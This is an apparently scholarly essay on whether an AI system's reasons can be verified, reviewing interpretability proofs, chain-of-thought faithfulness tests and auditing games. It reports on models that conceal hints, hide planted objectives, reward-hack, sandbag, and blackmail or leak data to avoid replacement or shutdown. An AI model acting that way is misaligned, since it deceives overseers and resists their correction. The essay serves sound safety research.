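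The argument resembles Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", in which every emerald examined so far fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are green until some future date and blue afterwards". Arvan applies the argument to a network's internal activity as well as its answers, because researchers can observe that activity only under a limited range of conditions. He concludes that safety tests and interpretability research can provide only an illusion of safety. Jahn and colleagues cite him when they argue for moving moral reasoning out of the network and into explicit rules.

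An obvious reply is that the argument proves too much. *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, raises a similar argument and notes that our evidence for gravity also fits endless theories on which gravity will stop working next year. We choose the simplest theory, but the questioner doubts that we can do the same with a language model, since its training may have had complicated side effects. Another participant gives the example of the circuit that divides numbers in a computer chip. Nobody could test every pair of numbers in a lifetime, so by the same argument nobody could ensure that the circuit works. After a faulty divider led to a recall that cost Intel $475 million in 1994, the company turned to formal verification and, according to this participant, has not had another major recall for that kind of design error.

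The argument applies to people too. A colleague who has been honest for 20 years might be following the rule "be honest until promoted". Arvan accepts this and thinks that we can keep AI in line only as we do people, through policing, incentives and social pressure. But *Why Human Alignment Works Without Interpretability* (2025), an essay on a personal blog, points out that these methods depend on a rough balance of power, in which no single person can overpower society. A very capable AI system might be able to. So although we often trust people without proof, we may need something better for machines.

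The chip example is the stronger reply, because a proof does not extrapolate from a sample. Suppose a network controls the bridge robot and its only input is the current grid. It cannot behave differently after a certain date, because nothing in its input or its fixed weights depends on the date. A verifier can run it on every grid, which rules out every rival function. A language model can find the date in its prompt, so the verifier would have to check far more cases. A model with a limited prompt length accepts only a finite number of prompts, not "uncountably" many as Arvan says, so the difficulty is again the amount of computation.

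In the journal article, Arvan also concludes that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, because misaligned functions vastly outnumber aligned ones. This would follow if training picked a function at random from all of them, but training favors some functions over others, as the CoinRun agent's strong preference for running right shows. That agent learned the wrong goal, so the example is little reassurance about alignment, but it does show that we can't work out the odds by counting functions. Arvan's argument is a good objection to inferring a model's future conduct from a sample of tests, but it does not apply where a proof covers every input.

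### Two alarms with the same outputs

Even a complete table of inputs and outputs may not determine the reason behind the outputs. Suppose two divers, Ana and Ben, must dive together, and an alarm should sound whenever exactly one of them is underwater. Engineers could program it in two ways that give the same outputs. The lone-diver alarm checks whether Ana is down alone and whether Ben is down alone, and sounds if either is true. The headcount alarm checks whether anyone is down and whether everyone is down, and sounds if the first is true and the second is false.

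| Underwater | Ana alone? | Ben alone? | Anyone down? | Everyone down? | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | no | no | no | no | silent |
| Ana | yes | no | yes | no | sounds |
| Ben | no | yes | yes | no | sounds |
| both | no | no | yes | yes | silent |

The two alarms agree in all four cases, so no test of their behaviour can tell them apart. The lone-diver alarm responds to a diver without a partner, and the headcount alarm responds to an incomplete group. Suppose a third diver, Cal, joins the club and the engineers extend both programs in the natural way. When Ana and Ben dive and Cal stays on deck, the headcount alarm sounds, but the lone-diver alarm is silent because nobody is alone.

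Suppose a neural network has learned to control the alarm for two divers. Feature attribution, a popular way to explain a network's decision, gives each input a share of the credit for the output. The Shapley method, a standard way of dividing the credit, gives each diver a share of zero when both are down. Ana's dive turns the alarm on if she goes first and off if she goes second, and these effects cancel when the method averages them. The alarm would sound if only one of them came up, but a reader who saw the two zeros might conclude that neither diver matters.

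*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that this weakness is general. The theorem covers methods, including the Shapley method, whose shares add up to the change in output from a baseline and combine in a simple way when models are added together. When the type of model is flexible enough, such methods can be no better than random guessing at showing how the output would respond to a change in an input. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out, which takes four runs with two divers.

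The verifier can't tell the lone-diver alarm from the headcount alarm using those four runs, so she has to intervene inside the network. Suppose a neuron might encode either "Ana is down alone" or "everyone is down". She can find out which in three steps.

1. She runs the network with only Ana underwater and records the neuron's value.
2. She runs it again with both divers underwater and replaces the neuron's value with the recorded one. The alarm should now sound on either reading, because Ana now counts as alone, or the group as incomplete.
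3. She repeats the replacement with both divers on deck. If the neuron encodes "Ana is down alone", the alarm should sound. If it encodes "everyone is down", the alarm should stay silent.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these replacements that produce the predicted output. If it is 100%, the network's internal states respond to interventions just as the proposed algorithm's variables would. This measure comes much closer to testing operative reasons than any test of behaviour alone.

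### Too many explanations that fit

But one network can pass this test for several algorithms. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute the same function as the divers' alarm. They tried two candidate algorithms and found both in the network with perfect accuracy, in a total of 159 placements.

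They also worked in the opposite direction, first looking for circuits, parts of the network that give the right outputs when everything else is deleted, and then trying to interpret each circuit as a series of logical steps. The network contained 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. When they increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to about four functions.

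These totals overstate the problem because they count the same algorithm in two different sets of neurons as two incompatible explanations, and somebody who wants to know a robot's reason doesn't care which neurons encode it. Also, deleting the rest of the network shows only that a circuit could do the job alone, not that the whole network relies on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would require researchers to justify leaving a component out. The two algorithms that both passed the intervention test are still a real problem, because they are different accounts of what the network is doing.

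As long as only Ana and Ben dive, any explanation is good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues take seriously the view that this is all an explanation needs to do, and physicists do use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently and make the same predictions. But if engineers retrain the network for three divers, its behaviour may depend on which variables it was already using.

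The networks in these experiments are very small, and the ambiguity might shrink in large ones. Méloux and colleagues think anyone who expects this should explain why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. To say that a network encodes "someone is drowning", a researcher needs a map from the network's activations to that variable. They show that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that gives the same outputs. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. A sufficiently powerful map can then recover the input from the activations and calculate the variable itself, even if the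 network does not.

They tested this on a task in which a language model completes sentences such as "Ana and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave the bag to". Using complicated maps, they found the algorithm for this task, with 100% accuracy, in models whose weights were still random. They also found it in small trained models that could not do the task. A researcher using such a map could likewise appear to find concern for drowning people in an untrained network.

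Restricting the maps to linear ones, which only take weighted sums of activations, avoids this result, and most researchers already do so. But there is good evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and a linear map would miss those. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. They did find that, as training progressed, a simpler map was enough for a perfect match, so the map's complexity may indicate how much of the algorithm is really in the network. Nobody has yet turned this into a threshold that a verifier could use.

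### Verified explanations

A verifier can avoid the problem of maps by checking only which inputs a decision depends on. A formally verified explanation is a smallest set of inputs whose current values guarantee the decision, whatever the other inputs are. For small networks, a solver can often prove this by ruling out many possible counterexamples at once.

Suppose a rescue robot has four yes-or-no inputs that record whether someone is drowning, whether that person is an employee, whether the package is urgent, and whether it is raining. An employee is drowning, and the robot goes to help. The verifier holds the first input fixed and checks all eight combinations of the other three. If the robot attempts a rescue in all eight, "someone is drowning" is a verified explanation. This proves that the robot does not require the person to be an employee. If the robot ignores drowning non-employees,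 the explanation must include employment. Training data in which every drowning person was an employee could not show which of these rules the robot had learned.

There can be more than one smallest set. If two cameras both report a drowning man and the robot responds to either, each report is a complete explanation by itself. A more important limitation is that verified explanations depend only on inputs and outputs. The explanation for the divers' alarm is always both divers' positions, whichever program is running. The robot that rescues for points and the robot that rescues because people are drowning have the same verified explanations if they behave identically on all inputs.

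The method also needs inputs that people can interpret. If the robot's only input is a camera image, a verified explanation is a set of pixels. A proof that 300 particular pixels guarantee a rescue does not show whether the network responded to a drowning man, an orange life jacket or the foam around him.

### Proofs built from understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use knowledge of a network's internal workings to prove claims about its performance. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible sequences, few enough to check every one. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

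Gross and colleagues then worked out how the networks did it. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention determines how much each item in a sequence contributes to the answer. In these networks, a number received about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, so the largest usually received most of the attention. The network then copied whatever it attended to, and the order of the numbers hardly mattered.

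This understanding makes a shorter proof possible. The network must get the sequence 9, 4, 30, 7 right, for example, if it gets all the relevant simpler sequences of the same numbers right, such as 9, 9, 30, 7 and 4, 4, 30, 7. Even shorter proofs treat many numbers together and assume the worst case for any details they skip. The table gives the approximate number of calculations for several proofs and the accuracy they guarantee, averaged over the 151 networks.

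| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder worst-case estimates | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about one four-millionth of the computation of the first and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The last row shows how much the guarantee depends on the details of the proof. That proof adds together the worst cases of two quantities, even when no single sequence could produce both. In one of its other variants, the guaranteed accuracy fell almost to zero.

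All these guarantees are valid even if the explanation behind them is bad, because the proof assumes the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. A bad explanation only makes the guarantee weaker. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general test of explanations, because a faithful explanation should lead to a proof that is both short and strong. In Gross and colleagues' experiments, networks that matched a simplified description more closely tended to get better guarantees from proofs of the same type.

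The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger networks is noise. Every explanation leaves out small, apparently random contributions, and a proof has to allow for them all pushing in the same direction. If the unexplained part of each layer can change a signal by up to 10%, the signal could grow by a factor of about 117 over 50 layers in the worst case, although random changes would mostly cancel out. Gross and colleagues had this problem even with one layer, because attention multiplies several matrices together. When they simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, and suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens, which would give up some certainty.

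Their networks had 8,320 parameters, far fewer than language models with billions. Later work has extended the method to other tasks, such as multiplying elements of mathematical groups, which Wu and colleagues (2024) studied in trained networks with a single hidden layer. These are still toy networks, and none of the tasks involves anything like a moral decision.

### Specifying "for this reason"

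Gross and colleagues' method can prove bounds on any aspect of performance that somebody can specify formally. "Output the largest number" is easy to specify. A specification of "rescues him because he is drowning" might require the following:

1. Some internal variable is on whenever someone is drowning and off otherwise.
2. If the verifier switches it off while someone is drowning, the robot does not attempt a rescue.
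3. If she switches it on while nobody is drowning, the robot attempts one.
4. While it is on, changing the points that the robot expects to earn makes no difference.

This goes further than the proofs about the largest number, which guarantee correct answers but not how the network arrives at them. But the first condition needs a definition of drowning that applies to camera images, and nobody has one. It also needs a limit on how complicated the map to the internal variable may be, since otherwise a network with random weights could meet it. The second and third conditions put the network into states that may never occur in normal use, so somebody has to decide whether its behaviour in those states counts.

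A further problem is that rival variables can match in every situation. If every rescue in the robot's world earns points, "someone is drowning" and "a rescue would earn points" are always true together, so the same neurons could represent either. The fourth condition helps only if the verifier can identify the expected points separately. She could add situations where a rescue earns nothing, but a robot that was never trained on them may have no settled response to them.

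With a complete specification, a proof could establish conformity if the teachers had written down the reason they meant to teach. It could also establish faithfulness if the stated reason in the robot's log came from the same internal variable. Neither kind of proof exists yet for a learned moral reason, even in a small network. No such proof could establish soundness, because that is an ethical question.

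Existing methods come closer to proving stability than the other claims. For a small network with fixed weights, a verifier can prove that certain behaviour holds for every input in a specified range. If the specification included the internal variable, the verifier could in principle prove the same about the reason. The proof would apply only to those weights, so any further training would require a new proof.

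## Experiments in which the true reason is known

A verifier who looks inside a robot's trained network may conclude that the robot rescues people because they are drowning, but she usually has no known answer to check this against. Researchers avoid this problem by choosing the reason themselves. They add a cue to a question, train a preference into a model or give it a secret objective, then compare what they planted with the model's own explanation or with an investigator's findings.

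Researchers need to check that the planting worked, because a model can ignore a cue or learn only part of a preference. Even when it has worked, they know only one consideration that affects the model's answers, and there may be others.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Language models often write out their working before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and it looks like a record of the model's reasons. It is hard to establish whether it is one because, as *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) points out, the real process behind an answer may be extremely complex. The usual solution is to test a single influence:

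1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a different option.
3. If the model switches to the hinted option, check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

Suppose a model correctly answers that Jupiter has the shortest day of any planet. When the question includes a professor's opinion that the answer is Saturn, the model picks Saturn and writes a paragraph about how fast Saturn spins. Someone who reads only that paragraph would not know that the professor's opinion had changed the answer.

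Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this design in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features to their prompts, such as an answer from a supposed expert. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that these features systematically influenced the models' answers but did not appear in their explanations.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test in 2025 to reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. They used six types of hint. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so the detail in an explanation is not evidence that it is faithful.

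Further training with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct outcomes modestly raised the rates at which models mentioned the hints they used, but the improvement then levelled off. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more to earn reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This is probably the most worrying of these results, because developers would hope to detect such a learned habit by reading the chain of thought.

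Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of the six types of hint, a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29% of the runs with a hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied by type of hint and, across all models, was 53.9% for sycophancy hints, which appeal to someone's opinion, and 35.5% for hints that appeal to consistency.

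These percentages depend on how the cases are judged. In related work, Young applied three automatic classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For sycophancy hints, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than by chance. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Young infers that models recognise the influence and systematically suppress mention of it in their answers. That may be right, but a keyword can appear in the working without any admission that the hint made a difference, and final answers often leave out most of the working simply to be shorter.

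How often a model acknowledges one kind of hint can be a poor guide to how often it acknowledges another. In a study that Young also summarises, Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation can be faithful even if it leaves out the hint. Suppose a doctor changes her diagnosis after a colleague suggests another one. If the suggestion made her look at the scan again and the scan convinced her, then "because of the scan" is a faithful explanation, though an incomplete one. A hint could affect a model in the same way. But an overseer who wants to know whether flattery or a leaked answer affects a model's decisions can't learn this from an explanation that leaves it out.

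An acknowledged hint doesn't prove that the rest of the chain of thought is faithful either. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways in which it can fail, each with its own test:

- The model settles on an answer and then constructs a justification. Planted hints can reveal this.
- The model needs to write the text in order to reach its answer, but the words don't reflect the calculation. Researchers look for this by altering or deleting parts of the text and checking whether the answer suffers as it should.
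- The model hides information in its choice of words. If a paraphrase with the same apparent meaning makes the model perform worse, the exact wording was probably doing some of the work.

No single test detects all three failures, so a model that acknowledged every hint could still fail in the other two ways. Lanham and colleagues made changes of this kind to the chains of thought of Claude models and found that how much the text influenced the answer varied substantially between tasks.

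*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithfulness even without planted hints. On naturally worded prompts, models showed systematic biases that they did not mention, or used clearly illogical steps to simplify a problem. Reasoning models did better than others but were still sometimes unfaithful. The experiments with planted hints therefore seem to measure a real weakness, even if their percentages apply only to the hints and models tested. Newer models are not necessarily more faithful. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, suggests lower faithfulness in some scenarios than in a model of the previous generation.

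### Asking a model for its weights

Hint experiments test what a model mentions unprompted, but a model might be able to report much more if asked directly. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested this with randomly generated preferences.

The researchers invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between pairs of condos. The condos differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and +100. A condo's score was the sum of each attribute's value multiplied by its weight, and Macbeth chose the condo with the higher score. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights.

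The researchers then had the models make new choices and used these to work out the weights the models were actually using. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relationship.

| Weights compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted and used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
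| Reported and used | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reported and used, after training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reported by the original model and used by the trained one | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The first row shows that the planting worked. The last row shows that the models were not guessing from common sense about what people like in a condo. To train the models in self-report, Plunkett and colleagues showed each one the correct weights for half of the characters and tested it on the other half.

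They also tested the models on choices made by 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. Nobody had planted preferences for these characters, so the models relied on their own ideas about what each one would want. Training in self-report raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is the most encouraging result, because the reasons that matter in a deployed model are ones nobody deliberately planted. For comparison, the highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

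If the reported and actual weights followed bell curves centred on zero, a correlation of 0.75 would mean that the model got the direction wrong for about 23% of attributes, for example by reporting a preference for high ceilings when it was choosing low ones. At a correlation of 0.54, it would do so for about 32%. An engineer could use such reports as hypotheses to test, but they would not settle a dispute about the model's reason.

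Plunkett and colleagues didn't establish how the models produce their reports. The reports may draw on the models' internal states, or training on the choices may have separately taught the models to give matching descriptions. In the second case, later training could change the choices without changing the descriptions. The weights also only summarize how choices depend on attributes. As with the divers' alarm, two models could make the same choices through different internal processes, and this test would score their reports the same way. Nothing in the training gave the models an incentive to hide a preference.

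*Introspective Coupling* (2026) offers some evidence against the worry about outdated descriptions. A model was trained to explain its behaviour on one set of data while a second set changed its behaviour elsewhere. The model explained the newly learned behaviour with high accuracy, even though the second set contained no explanations.

Developers can also try to change a model's behaviour to match what it says. *Self-CTRL* (2026) reports that the model's stated rules were vague, and that training it to follow them pushed it towards generic good behaviour. After this training, a predictor that never saw the rules could guess the model's behaviour 78.5% of the time, up from 73.0%. Showing it the rules improved its guesses only slightly. If a model's stated reason is that it tries to be helpful and responsible, almost any decent answer will fit, so the fit is very little evidence of why the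 model gave that answer.

### Auditing a model with a secret

A model might hide its objective, so some researchers plant one and train the model not to reveal it. In an auditing game, investigators who don't know the objective then try to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. Their model's hidden objective was reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in how training measures success. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

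A model trained to keep a secret when it speaks as the assistant may still reveal it in other contexts, and two techniques from that study use this gap. In one, the investigator has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. In the other, the investigator removes the chat format and lets the model continue raw text.

Three successes out of four show that such an audit can work, but four teams are too few for a precise estimate of how often it will. If the teams are treated as independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. The result also covers only one model with one objective. In another game, run by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only converse with the models failed to identify which ones were deliberately underperforming.

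Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They planted 14 behaviours in a version of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with chat transcripts that demonstrated it and with documents that described it. They also used two methods of training the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. The stricter method, KTO, used the original confessions as examples of what not to say.

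The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Investigator's tools | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and many automatically generated raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and many automatically generated prompts for the user's next message | 53.2% |
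| Chat and many automatically generated openings that the model's reply must start with | 51.6% |
| Chat and a change to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The last tool did harm because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false confessions. Overall, tools that read the model's activations did worse than the best tools that used only text, but they sometimes helped a great deal with a particular secret. For one of the models that opposed AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 runs when it could also see a list of the concepts active inside the model, and in 14 when a second network described the activations in words.

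Finding relevant evidence was often not enough to identify the behavior. One set of models cheated on programming tasks by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the known tests. The tool for listing active concepts pointed to competitive programming problems, a good clue, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers planted and protected the secret. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for models trained on documents and given the milder protection, and 22.2% for models trained on transcripts and given the stricter protection. On the second group, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

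These figures do not give the probability that an audit of some other model will succeed. Suppose an audit never raises a false alarm, and a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden objective. If the audit finds a hidden objective 58% of the time when there is one, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5%. If it finds one only 22% of the time, the chance falls to about 8%. The developer can't tell which figure to use, because it doesn't know whether its model resembles the easy targets or the hard ones. Repeating the audit won't help much if the method consistently misses the kind of objective the model has.

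The benchmark is lenient towards investigators. Every model has a secret behaviour, so there is no test of how often an investigator wrongly accuses a model that has none, and nine of the ten guesses can be wrong without penalty. Investigators also have to identify only the behaviour, which is easier than identifying the reason for it. An investigator who discovers that a model criticises AI regulation succeeds whether the model's reason is that regulation harms people or that it would restrict AI systems like itself.

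### Are planted reasons easier to find?

Planted reasons may well be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and easily interpreted part of its internal activity. A reason that developed over months of ordinary training on many tasks may be spread more widely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether an auditing tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with naturally occurring ones.

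The bias can also go the other way. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that clumsy planting can damage a model and make the planted secret harder to read. One collection examined in the paper contains small models with a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car. The original researchers had trained some of these models to reply only "yes" or "no", and a damaged model gave no explanation when an investigator asked for one.

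Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the car-buying models with the same rules by a gentler method. They applied the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate activations into words. The logit lens improved most on the models that recovered the most general ability. In a second collection of 19 models, the correlation between a model's general knowledge and the success of the logit lens was 0.76. But models that had learned their secret from documents had traces of it in their activations even on unrelated text, which would give an auditor an unrealistic advantage.

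Their remedies include blending the trained model's weights with those of the original, which should keep the planted behaviour but make the model otherwise act more normally. They also planted biases that a medical model could plausibly learn from ordinary data, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman. To check that the models had learned this reason and were not just diagnosing arthritis more often, the researchers compared cases with and without the feature meant to trigger the diagnosis. These biases make the test more realistic, but the researchers still decided what the wrong reason would be, and someone auditing a hospital's model would not know this.

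### Teaching the reason along with the action

Planting can also show whether people can choose the reason that a model learns. In the experiment with robot arms and coloured cubes, the reward model generalised far better when its training tied each preference to a stated reason. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports a similar pattern for classifiers. Those trained with explanations were almost always the most accurate on additional test sets, which the paper presents as evidence that they had learned the suggested reasons.

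In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents based the preferences on affordability, and the second's on a liking for American things. Both copies then learned the preferences from the same chats. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

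Since the chats were identical, the difference must come from the documents. The choices about cheese fit both reasons equally well, much as raters' choices could fit both honesty and tone, and the documents determined which reason the model learned. The experiment does not show how firmly either value controls the model. Having the model choose between a cheap imported car and an expensive American one would separate the two values more clearly than testing each one separately.

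Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem. They gave a model the role of a company's email agent, let it discover that the company might replace it, and recorded whether it did something harmful to avoid being replaced, such as leaking company data. The training chats were ordinary single exchanges that included no situations like this. The table gives the share of harmful outcomes.

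| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 68% | 54% |
| Example chats with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents explaining the principles, then example chats | 5% | 7% |

The documents' advantage may not last at larger scale. With enough example chats that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B approached zero even without the documents. The documents reduced the number of such chats needed by about a factor of 10. Teaching reasons is therefore efficient, but it might not achieve anything that a large number of good examples would not.

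Li and colleagues compared rules with reasons by writing three documents: one with five bare rules, one that also explained the values behind them, and one that instead added detailed subrules and was as long as the second. Both additions improved behaviour. With bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify harm at a rate of 20%. Subrules reduced this rate to 12% and explanations reduced it to 2%.

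Anthropic reports similar results for its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically in 22% of test scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaged research and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the training responses also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%.

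The most surprising training data contained no scenarios like those in the test. Instead, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Training on this data worked as well as the best training on test-like scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. Most of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should think and behave. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%. The rewriting changed the advice as well as the reasons for it, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

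In a smaller experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026, *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*) trained a model to put its final answers to maths questions in a box, then asked it about other subjects.

| What the training responses contained | Boxed answers on other subjects |
|---|---|
| Boxed answers only | 10.3% |
| "I always put my final answer in" a box, then the boxed answer | 94.5% |
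| A neutral sentence about the question belonging to a larger set, then the boxed answer | 62.5% |

The neutral sentence gives no reason for the box, yet it achieved about 62% of the improvement. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Other filler sentences did less, down to 21.5%, and only the real reason worked almost every time. Part of the real reason's effect seems to come from the model writing the sentence about boxes and then doing what it has just written. When the researchers put the sentence at the start of a response themselves, the model was more likely to box its answer. In that respect the stated reason is operative, because it helps to cause the action.

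Among models trained to resist being shut down, those that had learned from responses with the most explicit reasons for staying in operation resisted most strongly in new situations. Teaching reasons can therefore help a model apply a bad reason in new situations as effectively as a good one, and the method does not ensure that the reasons are sound.

Low rates of misbehaviour on a few tests do not ensure stability either. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the tests, hardly ever used blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training made more use of the newer methods. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like scenarios can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much, and that even a score of zero is not a guarantee. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*,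 by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, has since described further failures in frontier models, which sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers.

Later training can also remove what a model has learned. De la Fuente and Conmy took a model that had learned to behave well from chats like those of Li and colleagues, and trained it further on harmless, unrelated data. The model kept its general abilities but could lose the good behaviour. The behaviour lasted better if the model had also learned from documents explaining the principles, or if the original training had included some of the model's own ordinary responses.

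## Studies of moral reasoning in language models

Researchers who study the reasons behind an ordinary chatbot's moral judgements have no known answer to check their findings against, because nobody deliberately put those reasons there. Some studies collect the reasons a model states and judge how good they are. The others measure or alter the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and examine how these relate to its verdicts.

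Suppose a nurse asks a model whether to report a colleague who came to work drunk. The model says yes and gives the danger to patients as its reason. Researchers using the first design would judge whether that is a good reason and whether the model has missed anything important. Researchers using the second would look for activations that represent the danger and test whether those activations affect the answer. A model could do very well on the first test even if the danger did not influence its answer.

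### Why matching human verdicts is not enough

Most tests of moral reasoning have focused more on verdicts than on reasons. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared the model's answers with a reference standard, such as the judgements of crowd workers or experts.

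A model can match these verdicts without understanding what supports them. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare such a model to a system that perfectly predicts how people answer maths questions, and so would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. They cite a 2022 experiment in which language models got "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets, yet the researchers could flip the models' verdicts by rewording a question without changing its moral content.

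Scoring a model by how well it matches human judgements can also penalise good answers. Reasonable people disagree about many moral problems, so a model that departs from the majority may still have reasoned well. Combining people's views into one standard does not solve this, because the combined judgements can be inconsistent, as with the judges voting on a robot's priorities. Snoswell and colleagues would rather test whether a model's verdicts stay within an acceptable range, whether it can justify them, whether it treats similar cases alike and whether its mistakes are reasonable.

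Snoswell and colleagues also object to the test cases. A case such as "A colleague came to work drunk and nearly gave a patient the wrong dose" already identifies the relevant facts, whereas a real assistant might have to notice them in a month of shift notes. They say that with a tidy case, 99% of the work has already been done for the model. They found only one paper that gave models a raw stream of information.

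Of the 69 papers, 33 asked models for justifications and 27 judged the quality of the reasoning. None tested whether the justifications had produced the verdicts, so these papers can help show whether a model's stated reasons are sound, but not whether they are faithful.

### Noticing, weighing and justifying

Kilov and colleagues split moral reasoning into five tasks: noticing the relevant facts, weighing them, saying why each one matters, reaching an overall judgement, and recognising what further information would help. Six language models and a group of ordinary people did all five tasks for 12 cases from published datasets. Another 590 people then picked the better of two answers on each task.

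In a second experiment, the researchers used 12 unpublished cases with less morally loaded language, in which the relevant facts were mixed with irrelevant details. They recruited 586 new raters and added answers from professional philosophers. The table shows how often a rater would judge a model's answer better than an ordinary person's at identifying the relevant facts. The percentages are calculated from the published coefficients using the Bradley–Terry formula.

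| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
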